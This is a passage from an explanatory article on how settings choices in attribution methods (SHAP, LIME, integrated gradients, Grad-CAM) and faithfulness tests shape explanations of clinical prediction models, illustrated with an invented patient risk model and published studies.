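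For a clinician who wants to know why an alert fired, the interventional version seems the better default. However, it mixes one patient's values with another's, which can create impossible patients, such as one with a diastolic pressure above the systolic. The attributions then depend partly on how the model behaves for those patients. The observational version avoids this but requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. It can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on something its developers left out, such as ethnicity.

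The name SHAP does not show whether the software computed the observational or the interventional version. Chen and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but used the interventional version in practice as an approximation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial. The meaning of "interventional" also needs checking, because *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for filling in absent inputs according to a causal model of the data, so that setting one input also changes those it affects.

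### A baseline of zero

Integrated gradients needs a single reference, usually called the baseline. Zero for every input is a common choice, but it can be a poor one for laboratory values. For example, a risk score might add 0.05 for each mmol/L of potassium and the same for lactate. A patient has a normal potassium of 4.0 and a lactate of 4.0, which is well above the usual value of about 1. With a baseline of zero, each input gets an attribution of 0.20. With a baseline of 4.0 for potassium and 1.0 for lactate, potassium gets 0 and lactate gets 0.15.

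The explanation that uses zero as its baseline is arithmetically correct. Potassium contributes as much as lactate to the difference in prediction between this patient and someone with no potassium in the blood. Clinicians don't need that comparison, because nobody can live without potassium. Developers often rescale laboratory values before training so that zero means the average in the training data. This baseline is more sensible, but it may not match any real patient either. For example, if raised lactate is recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average might be 0.25, a value no patient can have.

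For images, a baseline of zero usually means black. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network relies on it. On a chest X-ray, the dark area of air left by a collapsed lung could therefore get little attribution even if the network relied on its darkness. A white baseline would instead undervalue bright areas such as bone.

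One advantage of a black baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi note, is that the images on the straight path from black to the original are dimmer versions of the same picture. Shapley values with the same baseline use mixtures of black and original pixels, which look less like the network's training images.

In CT scans, the meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the software has scaled the data. On the standard scale, water is 0 and air is about −1,000, so a volume of zeros represents water. If the software has shifted the scale so that the darkest value is 0, the zeros represent air. In *MUPAX*, Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues (2025) used a zero baseline with 50 steps on 1,110 chest CT scans, where the task was to recognise COVID-19. Interpreting the resulting heatmaps requires knowing the scaling as well as the baseline.

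### The score or class explained

The same model can produce a probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability) and a yes-or-no decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that explanations of these three outputs can disagree about which input matters most, and even about whether an input raises or lowers the result.

In the invented model, the alert fires at a risk of 0.30. An explanation of the decision scores the output as 1 when the alert fires and 0 when it doesn't, starting from a patient with no findings. Raised lactate alone triggers the alert, while low blood pressure and raised creatinine trigger it only together. When the three findings are added one at a time, lactate sets off the alert in four of the six possible orders, and blood pressure and creatinine do so in one each.

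| Output explained | Lactate | Blood pressure | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds of the risk | 1.73 | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| Whether the alert fires | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Lactate matters most in every row, but creatinine matters as much as blood pressure for the decision and much less than blood pressure for the size of the risk. A doctor who asks why the alert fired therefore needs a different explanation from a doctor who asks why the risk is so high. Explaining the decision by comparison with the patient who has only raised lactate gives no attributions, because the alert fires for that patient too.

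With image networks, the user also has to choose which class to explain. *M3d-CAM* (2020), a paper on software for medical heatmaps, describes how Grad-CAM isolates the chosen class by setting the others to zero before working backwards through the network. If the software always explains the predicted class, as in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (2025), two patients with different predictions get heatmaps for different outcomes. A radiologist who compared the heatmaps without knowing this could easily misread them.

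Grad-CAM normally uses the class score before the network converts the scores into probabilities, as *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes. A region that raises the scores for pneumonia and heart failure equally could therefore appear on the pneumonia heatmap even though it does not favour pneumonia over heart failure. Explaining the difference between the two scores would answer the question of a doctor who is deciding between the two diagnoses.

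### LIME's neighbourhood width

Visani and colleagues showed that a wider neighbourhood makes LIME more stable but less accurate close to the patient. The width also changes what the coefficients measure. The invented model is small enough to show how, because switching its three findings on and off gives only eight possible copies of the patient.

In a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives almost no weight to copies with more than one finding switched off. Removing lactate alone lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.30, removing blood pressure lowers it to 0.40 and removing creatinine lowers it to 0.70, so LIME's coefficients are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. In a very wide neighbourhood, all eight copies count equally and the coefficients are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, the same as the SHAP values calculated with a patient with no findings as the baseline.

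The narrow explanation shows what would happen to the predicted risk if one finding returned to normal and the others stayed as they are. That is close to a treatment question, though the model can't show whether correcting the blood pressure would help the patient. The wide explanation shows the average effect of each finding over all combinations of the others.

Both widths give the same ranking here. If creatinine added 0.28 to the risk instead of 0.10, it would rank second in the wide neighbourhood, ahead of blood pressure at 0.25, but third in the narrow one, behind blood pressure at 0.40. Most widths fall between these two and have no simple clinical interpretation.

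### How the software cuts up an image

LIME and most image versions of SHAP score regions instead of single pixels, so they can't separate two things in the same region. Grouping inputs in tabular data has the same effect. If the invented model's software treated lactate and blood pressure as one input called "signs of shock", that input would get 0.60, and the joint 0.30 wouldn't have to be divided. The explanation would be simpler, but it wouldn't show a doctor how much each measurement contributed.

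In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) measured how the choice of regions affects LIME's explanations for images of blood cells. They trained a network that detected malaria with 96 per cent accuracy on test images. They selected 100 infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and the network recognised 85. For each of the 85, they compared the region LIME ranked highest with an area that people had marked by hand, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

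| Way of cutting the image | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The network and the images were the same throughout, so the differences come from the regions and possibly from LIME's random sampling. With the default regions, the highlighted area could include a lot of irrelevant cell. But Schallner and colleagues tuned the alternatives to match the hand-marked areas as closely as possible, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. A region that fits neatly around the parasite will score well whenever LIME selects it. The scores don't show whether the network also used something next to the parasite. Schallner and colleagues expect Compact-Watershed to do worse where the important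 features are large and uneven.

Brain scans are harder to divide into regions. In *MRxaI* (2023), Blake, Chockler and colleagues applied several attribution methods to a network that finds tumours in MRI slices from 110 patients. LIME cut each slice into about 40 regions, which were mostly larger than the relevant anatomy and didn't follow its outlines. By default, LIME hides a region by setting every pixel to the region's average brightness. A bright tumour that fills its region stays bright, so the altered copy may be almost the same as the original. Blake and colleagues found that the altered copies lacked variety and called this way of hiding a region clinically meaningless.

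SHAP hid parts of the same slices by blurring them. Different sizes of blur window gave different explanations, some of them empty, and no size worked best in a small trial. Blake and colleagues settled on 64 by 64 pixels. They left most settings at their defaults, so their poor results for LIME and SHAP reflect those defaults more than what careful users could achieve.

Changing how SHAP groups pixels also changes its attributions. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) compared the rectangular grid in the official SHAP package with SLIC and their own method, which tries to follow the outlines of objects. They argue that the grid and SLIC can split one object or merge unrelated ones. A clinician can sometimes supply the outlines instead. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw their own regions, for instance around a skin lesion, because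 LIME's automatic ones are unsafe for many medical images. Users can then ask about the lesion's border or the skin beside it, but the explanation is limited to structures they thought to draw.

### The Grad-CAM layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layer because earlier ones located objects less well. That advice holds only if the last layer still has enough cells to be useful. In a brain MRI network described by Blake and colleagues, it had too few: 3 × 3 × 3 cells for an input of 120 × 120 × 120 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), or 64,000 voxels per cell. If the image is about 20 centimetres across, each cell covers a cube nearly 7 centimetres wide, so a heatmap could do little more than point to a part of the head. Enlarging and smoothing it to match the scan would make it look more precise without adding any information.

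An earlier layer would give a finer map of simpler patterns, such as edges, which may have less to do with the diagnosis. M3d-CAM's documentation recommends a late layer as a compromise between meaning and detail, but a map with only 27 cells shows little detail.

Changing the method may be better than changing the layer. Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks*, trained a network of this kind on scans from two London hospital trusts and used occlusion to examine its decisions. Occlusion covers one block of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes. The block size limits the detail, much as the choice of layer does. The stroke study used blocks of 18 × 18 × 4 voxels and moved them 10 × 10 × 3 voxels at a time. However, a radiologist can compare the size of a block with the size of a lesion,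 which is harder to do with a layer.

### Choosing the settings from the clinical question

Merrick and Taly recommend first deciding what comparison the explanation should make, then choosing a reference that fits it. In a hospital, the clinician can write that comparison as an ordinary question before anyone runs the software.

| What the clinician wants to know | Reference |
|---|---|
| Why is this patient at higher risk than a well patient? | Patients of similar age with normal results |
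| What has changed since yesterday? | The same patient's results from yesterday |
| Why see this patient before the others? | The other patients whose alerts have fired |
| Which treatable findings raise the risk? | The same patient with those findings set to normal |

The reference for treatable findings adapts a suggestion by Sundararajan and Najmi, who discuss a person refused a loan who can't change their age. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. For the invented patient with long-standing kidney disease, the reference would keep the raised creatinine, and lactate would get 0.35 and blood pressure 0.25.

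The written question usually also determines which model output to explain. An explanation of the decision answers "Why did the alert fire?", while an explanation of the probability answers "Why is the risk so high?" Interventional SHAP is the better fit for questions about what the model did. A question about a particular structure in a scan can also determine which regions the explanation uses, provided someone can outline the structure.

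For images, the reference is harder to find. Answering "Why does the network predict a tumour here?" requires a scan of the same brain without the tumour, and no such scan exists. Blake and colleagues suggest using a generative model to replace the hidden area with healthy-looking tissue. This would match the question much better than filling the area with black or grey pixels, but any mistake by the generative model would affect the explanation.

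Several references often fit the same question equally well. For example, lactate values of 0.8 and 1.5 are both normal, as are potassium values of 3.6 and 4.9. Across these ranges, lactate's attribution in the two-value risk score runs from 0.125 to 0.16 and potassium's from −0.045 to 0.02, so lactate ranks first whichever normal values the developer picks. If the order had changed, the question would have been too vague to determine which finding ranked first, and the clinician would have had to specify the comparison patient more precisely.

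Other settings have no clinical meaning, so a clinical question cannot determine them. They include the numerical value of LIME's kernel width, the number of inputs its formula may keep, the tuning of an automatic region method, SHAP's blur window, the Grad-CAM layer and the number of steps in integrated gradients. The user can increase the number of steps until the attributions add up correctly, but the other settings have no such check.

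For those settings, the practical course is to choose a reasonable range before seeing any results, run the method across it and check whether the leading findings hold. With LIME, a developer might halve and double the width. For an image, they might also halve and double the number of regions and compare where the highlighted areas fall. For the invented patient, lactate ranks first and blood pressure second at both extremes of width. In the version where creatinine adds 0.28, lactate still ranks first, but second place depends on the width, which no clinician could choose. The developer can then defend lactate as the leading finding, but has no clinical reason to rank either blood pressure or creatinine second.

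## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Extra sampling and a clear clinical question eliminate some candidate explanations, but several may remain. Faithfulness tests can help choose among them by changing some of the patient's inputs, running the model again, and comparing the new prediction with what each explanation implies. If an explanation ranks lactate first, for example, setting lactate to normal should lower the predicted risk more than setting creatinine to normal. No clinician has to judge the result, but someone has to decide how to change the inputs, and that decision often determines which explanation scores best.

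### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked input with its reference value and runs the model. It then replaces the second-highest as well, and continues until every input has its reference value. The predictions form a curve, and the area under it is

Area = (1/n) Σ ½ [f(x∖Sₖ₋₁) + f(x∖Sₖ)]

The sum runs over k from 1 to n, where n is the number of inputs. Sₖ is the group of the k highest-ranked inputs, and f(x∖Sₖ) is the prediction with that group at its reference values. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls early and the area is small. An insertion test starts with every input at its reference value and restores the patient's values in the same order, so a larger area means a better ranking.

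The invented patient has a predicted risk of 0.80, and the reference is a person with no abnormal findings. Replacing lactate alone lowers the risk by 0.50, replacing blood pressure alone lowers it by 0.40, and replacing creatinine alone lowers it by 0.10. If an explanation ranks lactate first, blood pressure second and creatinine third, the predictions in the deletion test are 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the area under the curve is 0.317. If it ranks blood pressure ahead of lactate, the predictions are 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the area is 0.350, which is slightly worse.

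| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, creatinine | 0.317 | 0.483 |
| Lactate, creatinine, blood pressure | 0.317 | 0.383 |
| Blood pressure, lactate, creatinine | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Blood pressure, creatinine, lactate | 0.383 | 0.317 |

The top two rankings tie on the deletion test because blood pressure and creatinine each add only 0.10 once lactate is normal, regardless of their order. The insertion test separates the rankings because it restores blood pressure when lactate is already back. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, get the same benefit by removing inputs separately from the top and bottom of the ranking and comparing the two drops. With a single reference, removing inputs from the bottom gives the insertion curve in reverse.

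### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two other tests score a short list R, such as the three findings on a clinician's screen. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formulas:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_R)

In x∖R the listed inputs are missing, and in x_R only the listed inputs remain. The tests come from work on text, where the software deletes words, but for laboratory values it has to fill in reference values instead. A good list has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction falls without it, and a low sufficiency score, because the list alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

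For the invented patient, a list with only lactate scores 0.50 for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A list with only blood pressure is worse on both tests, scoring 0.40 for comprehensiveness and 0.60 for sufficiency. A list with both findings scores 0.60 for comprehensiveness and 0.10 for sufficiency whichever finding comes first, so these tests can't distinguish candidates that list the same findings in a different order.

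A group of inputs can also score badly on sufficiency and still be a sufficient set, meaning one that keeps the model's decision unchanged when all other inputs take their reference values. Lactate alone is a sufficient set here, as are blood pressure and creatinine together, because a risk of 0.30 still triggers the alert.

### Infidelity

The tests so far use only the order of the inputs. Infidelity also checks the size of the attributions. It adds up the attributions for a change I in the inputs and compares the total with the actual change in the prediction:

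Infidelity = E[ (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of changes, and lower is better. Two LIME explanations of the invented patient show how much that distribution matters. With the very narrow neighbourhood, LIME gave lactate a weight of 0.50, blood pressure 0.40 and creatinine 0.10. With the very wide one, the weights were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. Both explanations rank the features in the same order, so a deletion test can't distinguish them.

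| Changes in the test | Narrow explanation | Wide explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One finding returns to normal | 0 | 0.015 |
| Any group of findings returns to normal, all groups equally likely | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The narrow explanation is better for single changes, and the wide one for groups of changes. Someone who can't decide on LIME's width therefore can't use infidelity to choose it, because choosing which changes to test is much the same decision.

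### Models whose true attributions are known

A developer can also run the attribution method on a model that is itself a simple formula, which the explanation should recover. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) propose this as a basic check in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They fitted a linear regression to the World Health Organization's life expectancy data, using 20 inputs such as economic and health indicators, and explained 100 predictions. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) recovered the regression's weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients recovered each weight multiplied by the input's value.

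Han and colleagues count the second result as a failure for continuous data, but it may be what a clinician wants. In the potassium example, the weight was 0.05 per mmol/L and the attribution against a baseline of zero was 0.20. Both numbers describe the model accurately, so the developer has to decide which one counts as the correct attribution before running the check.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model but misleading about the disease. If a lactate analyser reads too high in a warm room, a model can use room temperature to correct the reading, even though temperature has nothing to do with which patients deteriorate. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving importance to suppressors that have no statistical association with the outcome. Room temperature would be misleading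 in a list of risk factors, but an explanation that gives it importance is faithful to a model that uses it.

When the candidate explanations all come from one method, this check is most useful for finding faults in the software or the settings. A developer can fit a simple model to the hospital's own data and run the method on it with each candidate's settings. A candidate whose settings fail on the simple model is suspect, but one whose settings pass may still be wrong about the complex model in use.

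### The deletion test repeats the choice of reference

Lactate scored highest in the deletion test when the replacement values came from a person with no findings. When the values come from a patient whose only finding is raised lactate, replacing lactate does not change the risk, replacing blood pressure lowers it by 0.40, and replacing creatinine lowers it by 0.10. SHAP's attributions against this reference are the same, so it ranks blood pressure first, creatinine second and lactate last.

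| Ranking | Deletion area, no findings as reference | Deletion area, raised lactate as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, creatinine | 0.317 | 0.583 |
| Blood pressure, creatinine, lactate | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Average of all six possible rankings | 0.383 | 0.550 |

Each explanation outperforms the other when the deletion test uses its own reference. With the other reference, it does no better than a random ranking. The test therefore can't show which reference is right, so the choice has to be based on the clinical question.

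The same thing can happen with a random sample of reference rows. In the earlier example, the run with 19 raised-lactate rows out of 100 ranked lactate first, and the run with 25 ranked blood pressure first. Replacing the patient's lactate with the values in the first run's rows lowers the predicted risk by 0.405 on average, and replacing blood pressure lowers it by 0.400. With the second run's rows, the average reductions are 0.375 for lactate and 0.400 for blood pressure. Both explanations therefore pass if each is tested on the rows from its own run. The test needs to use the same reference rows for every candidate, preferably the whole reference population or a large new sample.

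Han and colleagues found a similar effect with a neural network that predicts life expectancy. When they replaced the lowest-ranked inputs with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best at identifying unimportant inputs. When they added random noise to those inputs instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They conclude that the type of change used in the test determines how well a method performs.

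### Unrealistic inputs

Deletion, like interventional SHAP, can create combinations of values that no patient could have. With images, putting a grey square over part of a chest X-ray can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction then falls, the square may have hidden useful information, or the network may be reacting to the square's edges. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues note in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* that insertion and deletion scores are sensitive to such artefacts.

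Suppose that a grey square lowers a network's cancer score by 0.15 wherever it is placed, and that a square of the same size over the region one explanation ranks highest lowers it by 0.25. Then only 0.10 of the drop is specific to that region. Covering randomly chosen regions of the same size and shape provides this comparison and takes little computation. Random regions are an imperfect control because a square over the lung may disturb the network more than one over the empty corner of the film, so they should come from the same part of the body as the highest-ranked one.

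More realistic replacements, such as values from similar patients or healthy-looking tissue, also help, but each type tests something slightly different. If one candidate beats another whether the replacement is blurring, average brightness or healthy tissue, the result is reasonably convincing. If the order changes with the replacement, the developer has learnt more about the replacements than about the explanations.

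Another option, used in a procedure called ROAR, is to remove the highest-ranked inputs from the training data as well and retrain the model. The new model is then trained on data with the same gaps it is tested on. However, the test now measures what a new model can do without those inputs. If urea and creatinine carry similar information, the new model can use urea in place of creatinine and lose little accuracy, even though the hospital's model relies on creatinine.

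### How large a difference should count

None of these tests defines a meaningful difference, so the developer has to set a threshold before seeing the scores. The difference should at least exceed the test's random error. In the population where a quarter of patients have raised lactate, replacing lactate lowers the risk by 0.50 when the row has a normal lactate and doesn't change it otherwise, while replacing blood pressure always lowers it by 0.40. The lactate reduction minus the blood pressure reduction is therefore +0.10 for three-quarters of the rows and −0.40 for the rest. The average is −0.025, which favours blood pressure.

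With 100 rows, the 95 per cent margin of error for this average is about ±0.042, so the test can't show which finding matters more. Reducing the margin to 0.025 takes roughly 290 rows. Comparing the two findings row by row is important because separate averages would hide how their results vary together.

Even with enough rows, a difference of 0.025 in risk is unlikely to change what a doctor does, so it would be sensible to call this a tie. Comprehensiveness is measured in units of predicted risk, so a clinician can say in advance whether a difference of 0.02 or 0.10 would matter. This is much harder with infidelity, because it is a squared error.

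A faithful explanation should at least do better than a random one. Spieker and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with random attributions on a dataset of Californian house prices and another of wine quality. They changed one input at a time and correlated the size of the change in the prediction with the size of that input's attribution. Random attributions gave a correlation of about zero. SHAP reached 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on the housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data. In 26 per cent of SHAP's explanations of wine quality, and 20 per cent of LIME's, changing the top-ranked input moved the prediction no more than changing the bottom-ranked one.

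Beating a random explanation is not enough. But some of these failures may have occurred because the test shifted every input by the same amount, whereas SHAP compares each input with a reference.

### Tests that rank the same explanations differently

Two faithfulness tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders without anyone having made a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if this happens for at least one model, input and pair of explanations. They use a model with four yes-or-no inputs, which outputs 20 when all four are present, to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another.

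| Attributions for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency of the top two (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness of the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The first gives exactly the fall in output when each input is removed on its own, so its infidelity is zero. Yet its top two inputs alone produce an output of only 1, the worst sufficiency score of the three. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding an input never lowers its output. This one constructed example shows that the tests are not interchangeable, though not how often they disagree in practice.

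Disagreement is common among real methods on medical images. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 explanation methods using 20 measures, more than half of them for faithfulness. Their data included retinal scans and three-dimensional images of organs, adrenal glands and blood vessels, as well as everyday photographs. For each method, they tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would.

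On two-dimensional images, this was true in 78 per cent of the combinations of network and dataset for Kernel SHAP, 56 per cent for LIME and Grad-CAM, and 33 per cent for integrated gradients. The average over all methods was 44 per cent. Someone using only one measure could therefore easily pick a method that ranks near the bottom on another.

Kowsar and colleagues tested 11 explanation methods on everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images. With the network ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on the photographs but 7.78 on CT images. With a vision transformer, another kind of network, it ranked best on CT. The ranks reflect stability and localisation as well as faithfulness. Kowsar and colleagues also enlarged many of the medical images from smaller versions, so the ranks may not predict performance on full hospital scans. Still, the results suggest that a method's good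 score on one network is weak evidence that it will score well on another.

Both benchmarks compare different methods using results averaged over many images. Candidates from one method for one patient are often more alike, so the tests might agree more about them. But when the differences are small, chance can more easily affect the results. Neither benchmark shows whether the tests would agree more or less on such candidates, so a developer who has several needs to test them instead of relying on the method's reputation.

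Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because an attribution has no fixed meaning. Comprehensiveness is the natural test if a clinician reads the top findings as the ones the prediction depended on. Sufficiency fits better if she reads them as enough to justify the alert, and infidelity fits better if she reads each number as the effect of changing that finding. This gives the developer a reason to choose one test before seeing the scores, but it won't help much if clinicians on the same ward read the display in different ways.

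### Why no explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues explain mathematically why a search for the most faithful explanation can have no general answer. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM, all fit a simple formula g to the model f around a patient x₀:

g* = argmin_g E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the patient's data, drawn from a chosen neighbourhood, and ℓ measures the formula's error after that change. The methods use different neighbourhoods and error measures. The best formula for one neighbourhood may not be the best for another.

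Their "no free lunch" theorem makes this precise. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple formula can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

In the invented model, d is 0.075. Leaving creatinine aside, the risks with both findings and with neither add up to 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80, while the risks with lactate alone and with blood pressure alone add up to 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Any formula that only adds up attributions must give the same total for both pairs. Its errors at the four points must make up the 0.30 difference, so at least one error is 0.30 / 4 = 0.075 or more.

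LIME's wide explanation is wrong by exactly 0.075 for every combination of findings. The narrow explanation is exact for the patient and for any single change to the patient's findings, but for someone with only raised creatinine it predicts a risk of −0.10, while the model gives 0.20. A clinician interested in one change at a time should still prefer the narrow explanation, because this absurd result concerns a patient she isn't asking about.

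The theorem is trivial when the model is as simple as the explanation, because d is then zero. It also doesn't imply that all explanations are equally good. For a given neighbourhood and measure of error, there is a best fit, and candidates that differ only by chance can be closer to it or further from it.

### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby changes

People often use an attribution to guess what would happen if an input changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these guesses can be no better than random. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of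 each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

A model whose only input is lactate might predict a risk of 0.10 at the reference lactate of 1.0 and 0.60 at the patient's lactate of 4.0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between these risks, 0.50. In one such model, the risk rises steadily with lactate. In a second, it peaks at a lactate of 3.5 and is falling at 4.0, and in a third it is flat from 3.5 onwards. The attribution is the same in all three, but a slightly lower lactate would reduce the patient's risk in the first model, increase it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

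Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models always exist under two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the patient's value, with some reference values further away. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to form straight-line segments joined at bends, as ordinary neural networks can. They can then construct a model with any chosen attribution and any chosen behaviour near the patient by bending it somewhere between the patient and the reference.

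The theorem follows from this construction. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling risk. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of recognising a model with the second behaviour, over all such models, and specificity is the lowest chance of recognising one with the first. Then

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule that uses only the attribution can beat that trade-off in the worst case.

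Besides analysing the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They changed inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the attributions showed which direction of change raised the output and which inputs mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. None of the datasets contained patient records or medical scans. The tests also covered only small changes, whereas SHAP compares the patient with a reference that may be very different.

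This remains a practical problem in medicine because researchers do read SHAP this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That inference can be wrong. The invented patient's lactate gets an attribution of zero when compared against the patient with raised lactate, yet returning it to normal would lower the risk by 0.50.

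Attributions still have several valid uses despite the theorems. A SHAP value can still correctly describe the comparison with the chosen reference. For a linear model, attributions show how the inputs affect the prediction, and the gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change in the inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that explanations of a complex model can be informative if the developer can guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for inputs close to the patient's. Without such a guarantee, it concludes, a single explanation doesn't establish anything definite about the model.

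### Testing the clinician's question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model as often as needed to answer it. If a doctor wants to know how the predicted risk would change with a lactate of 3.0 instead of 4.0, the software can run the model once with 3.0, without computing attributions.

For a question about a range of values, they show how many runs are enough. Suppose a change of up to δ in one input either has no effect or at some point changes the output by at least ε, and the output never changes more than K times as fast as the input. With n random trials, the chance of detecting an effect is at least

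1 − (1 − 2ε/(Kδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and K = 1, five trials give a 92 per cent chance. The number grows very quickly when many inputs can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90 per cent. That is feasible for a fast model but hopeless for every combination of pixels in an image.

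The invented model is small enough to test completely. It takes eight runs to find out which findings would have to return to normal to stop the alert, if a doctor asks. No single change stops it. Normal lactate alone leaves a risk of 0.30, and normal blood pressure alone leaves 0.40. Normal lactate together with either of the other findings lowers the risk to 0.20 and stops the alert, but normal blood pressure and creatinine together do not. A ranked list can't show this, even if it correctly puts lactate first. For a ward model with 40 inputs, there are 40 single changes and 780 pairs, which most software could run in seconds.

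Direct tests can also expose a problem with dividing joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, where American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries, even though correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use is wrong, the applicant won't know from the notice to check it. A doctor looking for a mistaken laboratory value could miss it in the same way.

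When two candidate explanations differ about something specific, the developer can test that point alone. Suppose one heatmap highlights a tumour and another highlights the hospital's label in the corner of the film. The developer can replace the label with labels from other hospitals, leave the rest of the film unchanged, and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the second heatmap has correctly identified an important influence on the prediction, and a good score for the first on a general deletion test is no reason to discard the second. The network might also rely on the tumour, in which case both heatmaps are partly right.

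## Judging whether an explanation is clinically plausible

Most radiologists will prefer a heatmap that highlights a tumour to one that highlights the hospital's label in the corner of the film, whether the network relied on the tumour or the label. They are judging clinical plausibility, which is easier to judge than faithfulness because nobody has to run the model again. Researchers also rely on plausibility heavily. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023; XAI is short for explainable AI) cites figures from a review by Nauta and colleagues. Of 181 papers that evaluated a new explanation method quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

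### Comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline

For medical images, researchers usually judge a heatmap against an outline that a radiologist has drawn around the abnormality. Software keeps the part of the heatmap above a chosen brightness and compares it with the area inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard coefficient, as in the malaria experiment, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the outline.

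Suppose a radiologist's outline of a pneumonia covers 100 small squares of a chest X-ray. One heatmap highlights 60 squares, all inside the outline. Another highlights 250 squares, including all 100 in the outline.

| Measure | Tight heatmap | Wide heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Dice coefficient | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Pointing game, if the brightest point is central | hit | hit |
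| Share of the pneumonia highlighted | 60% | 100% |

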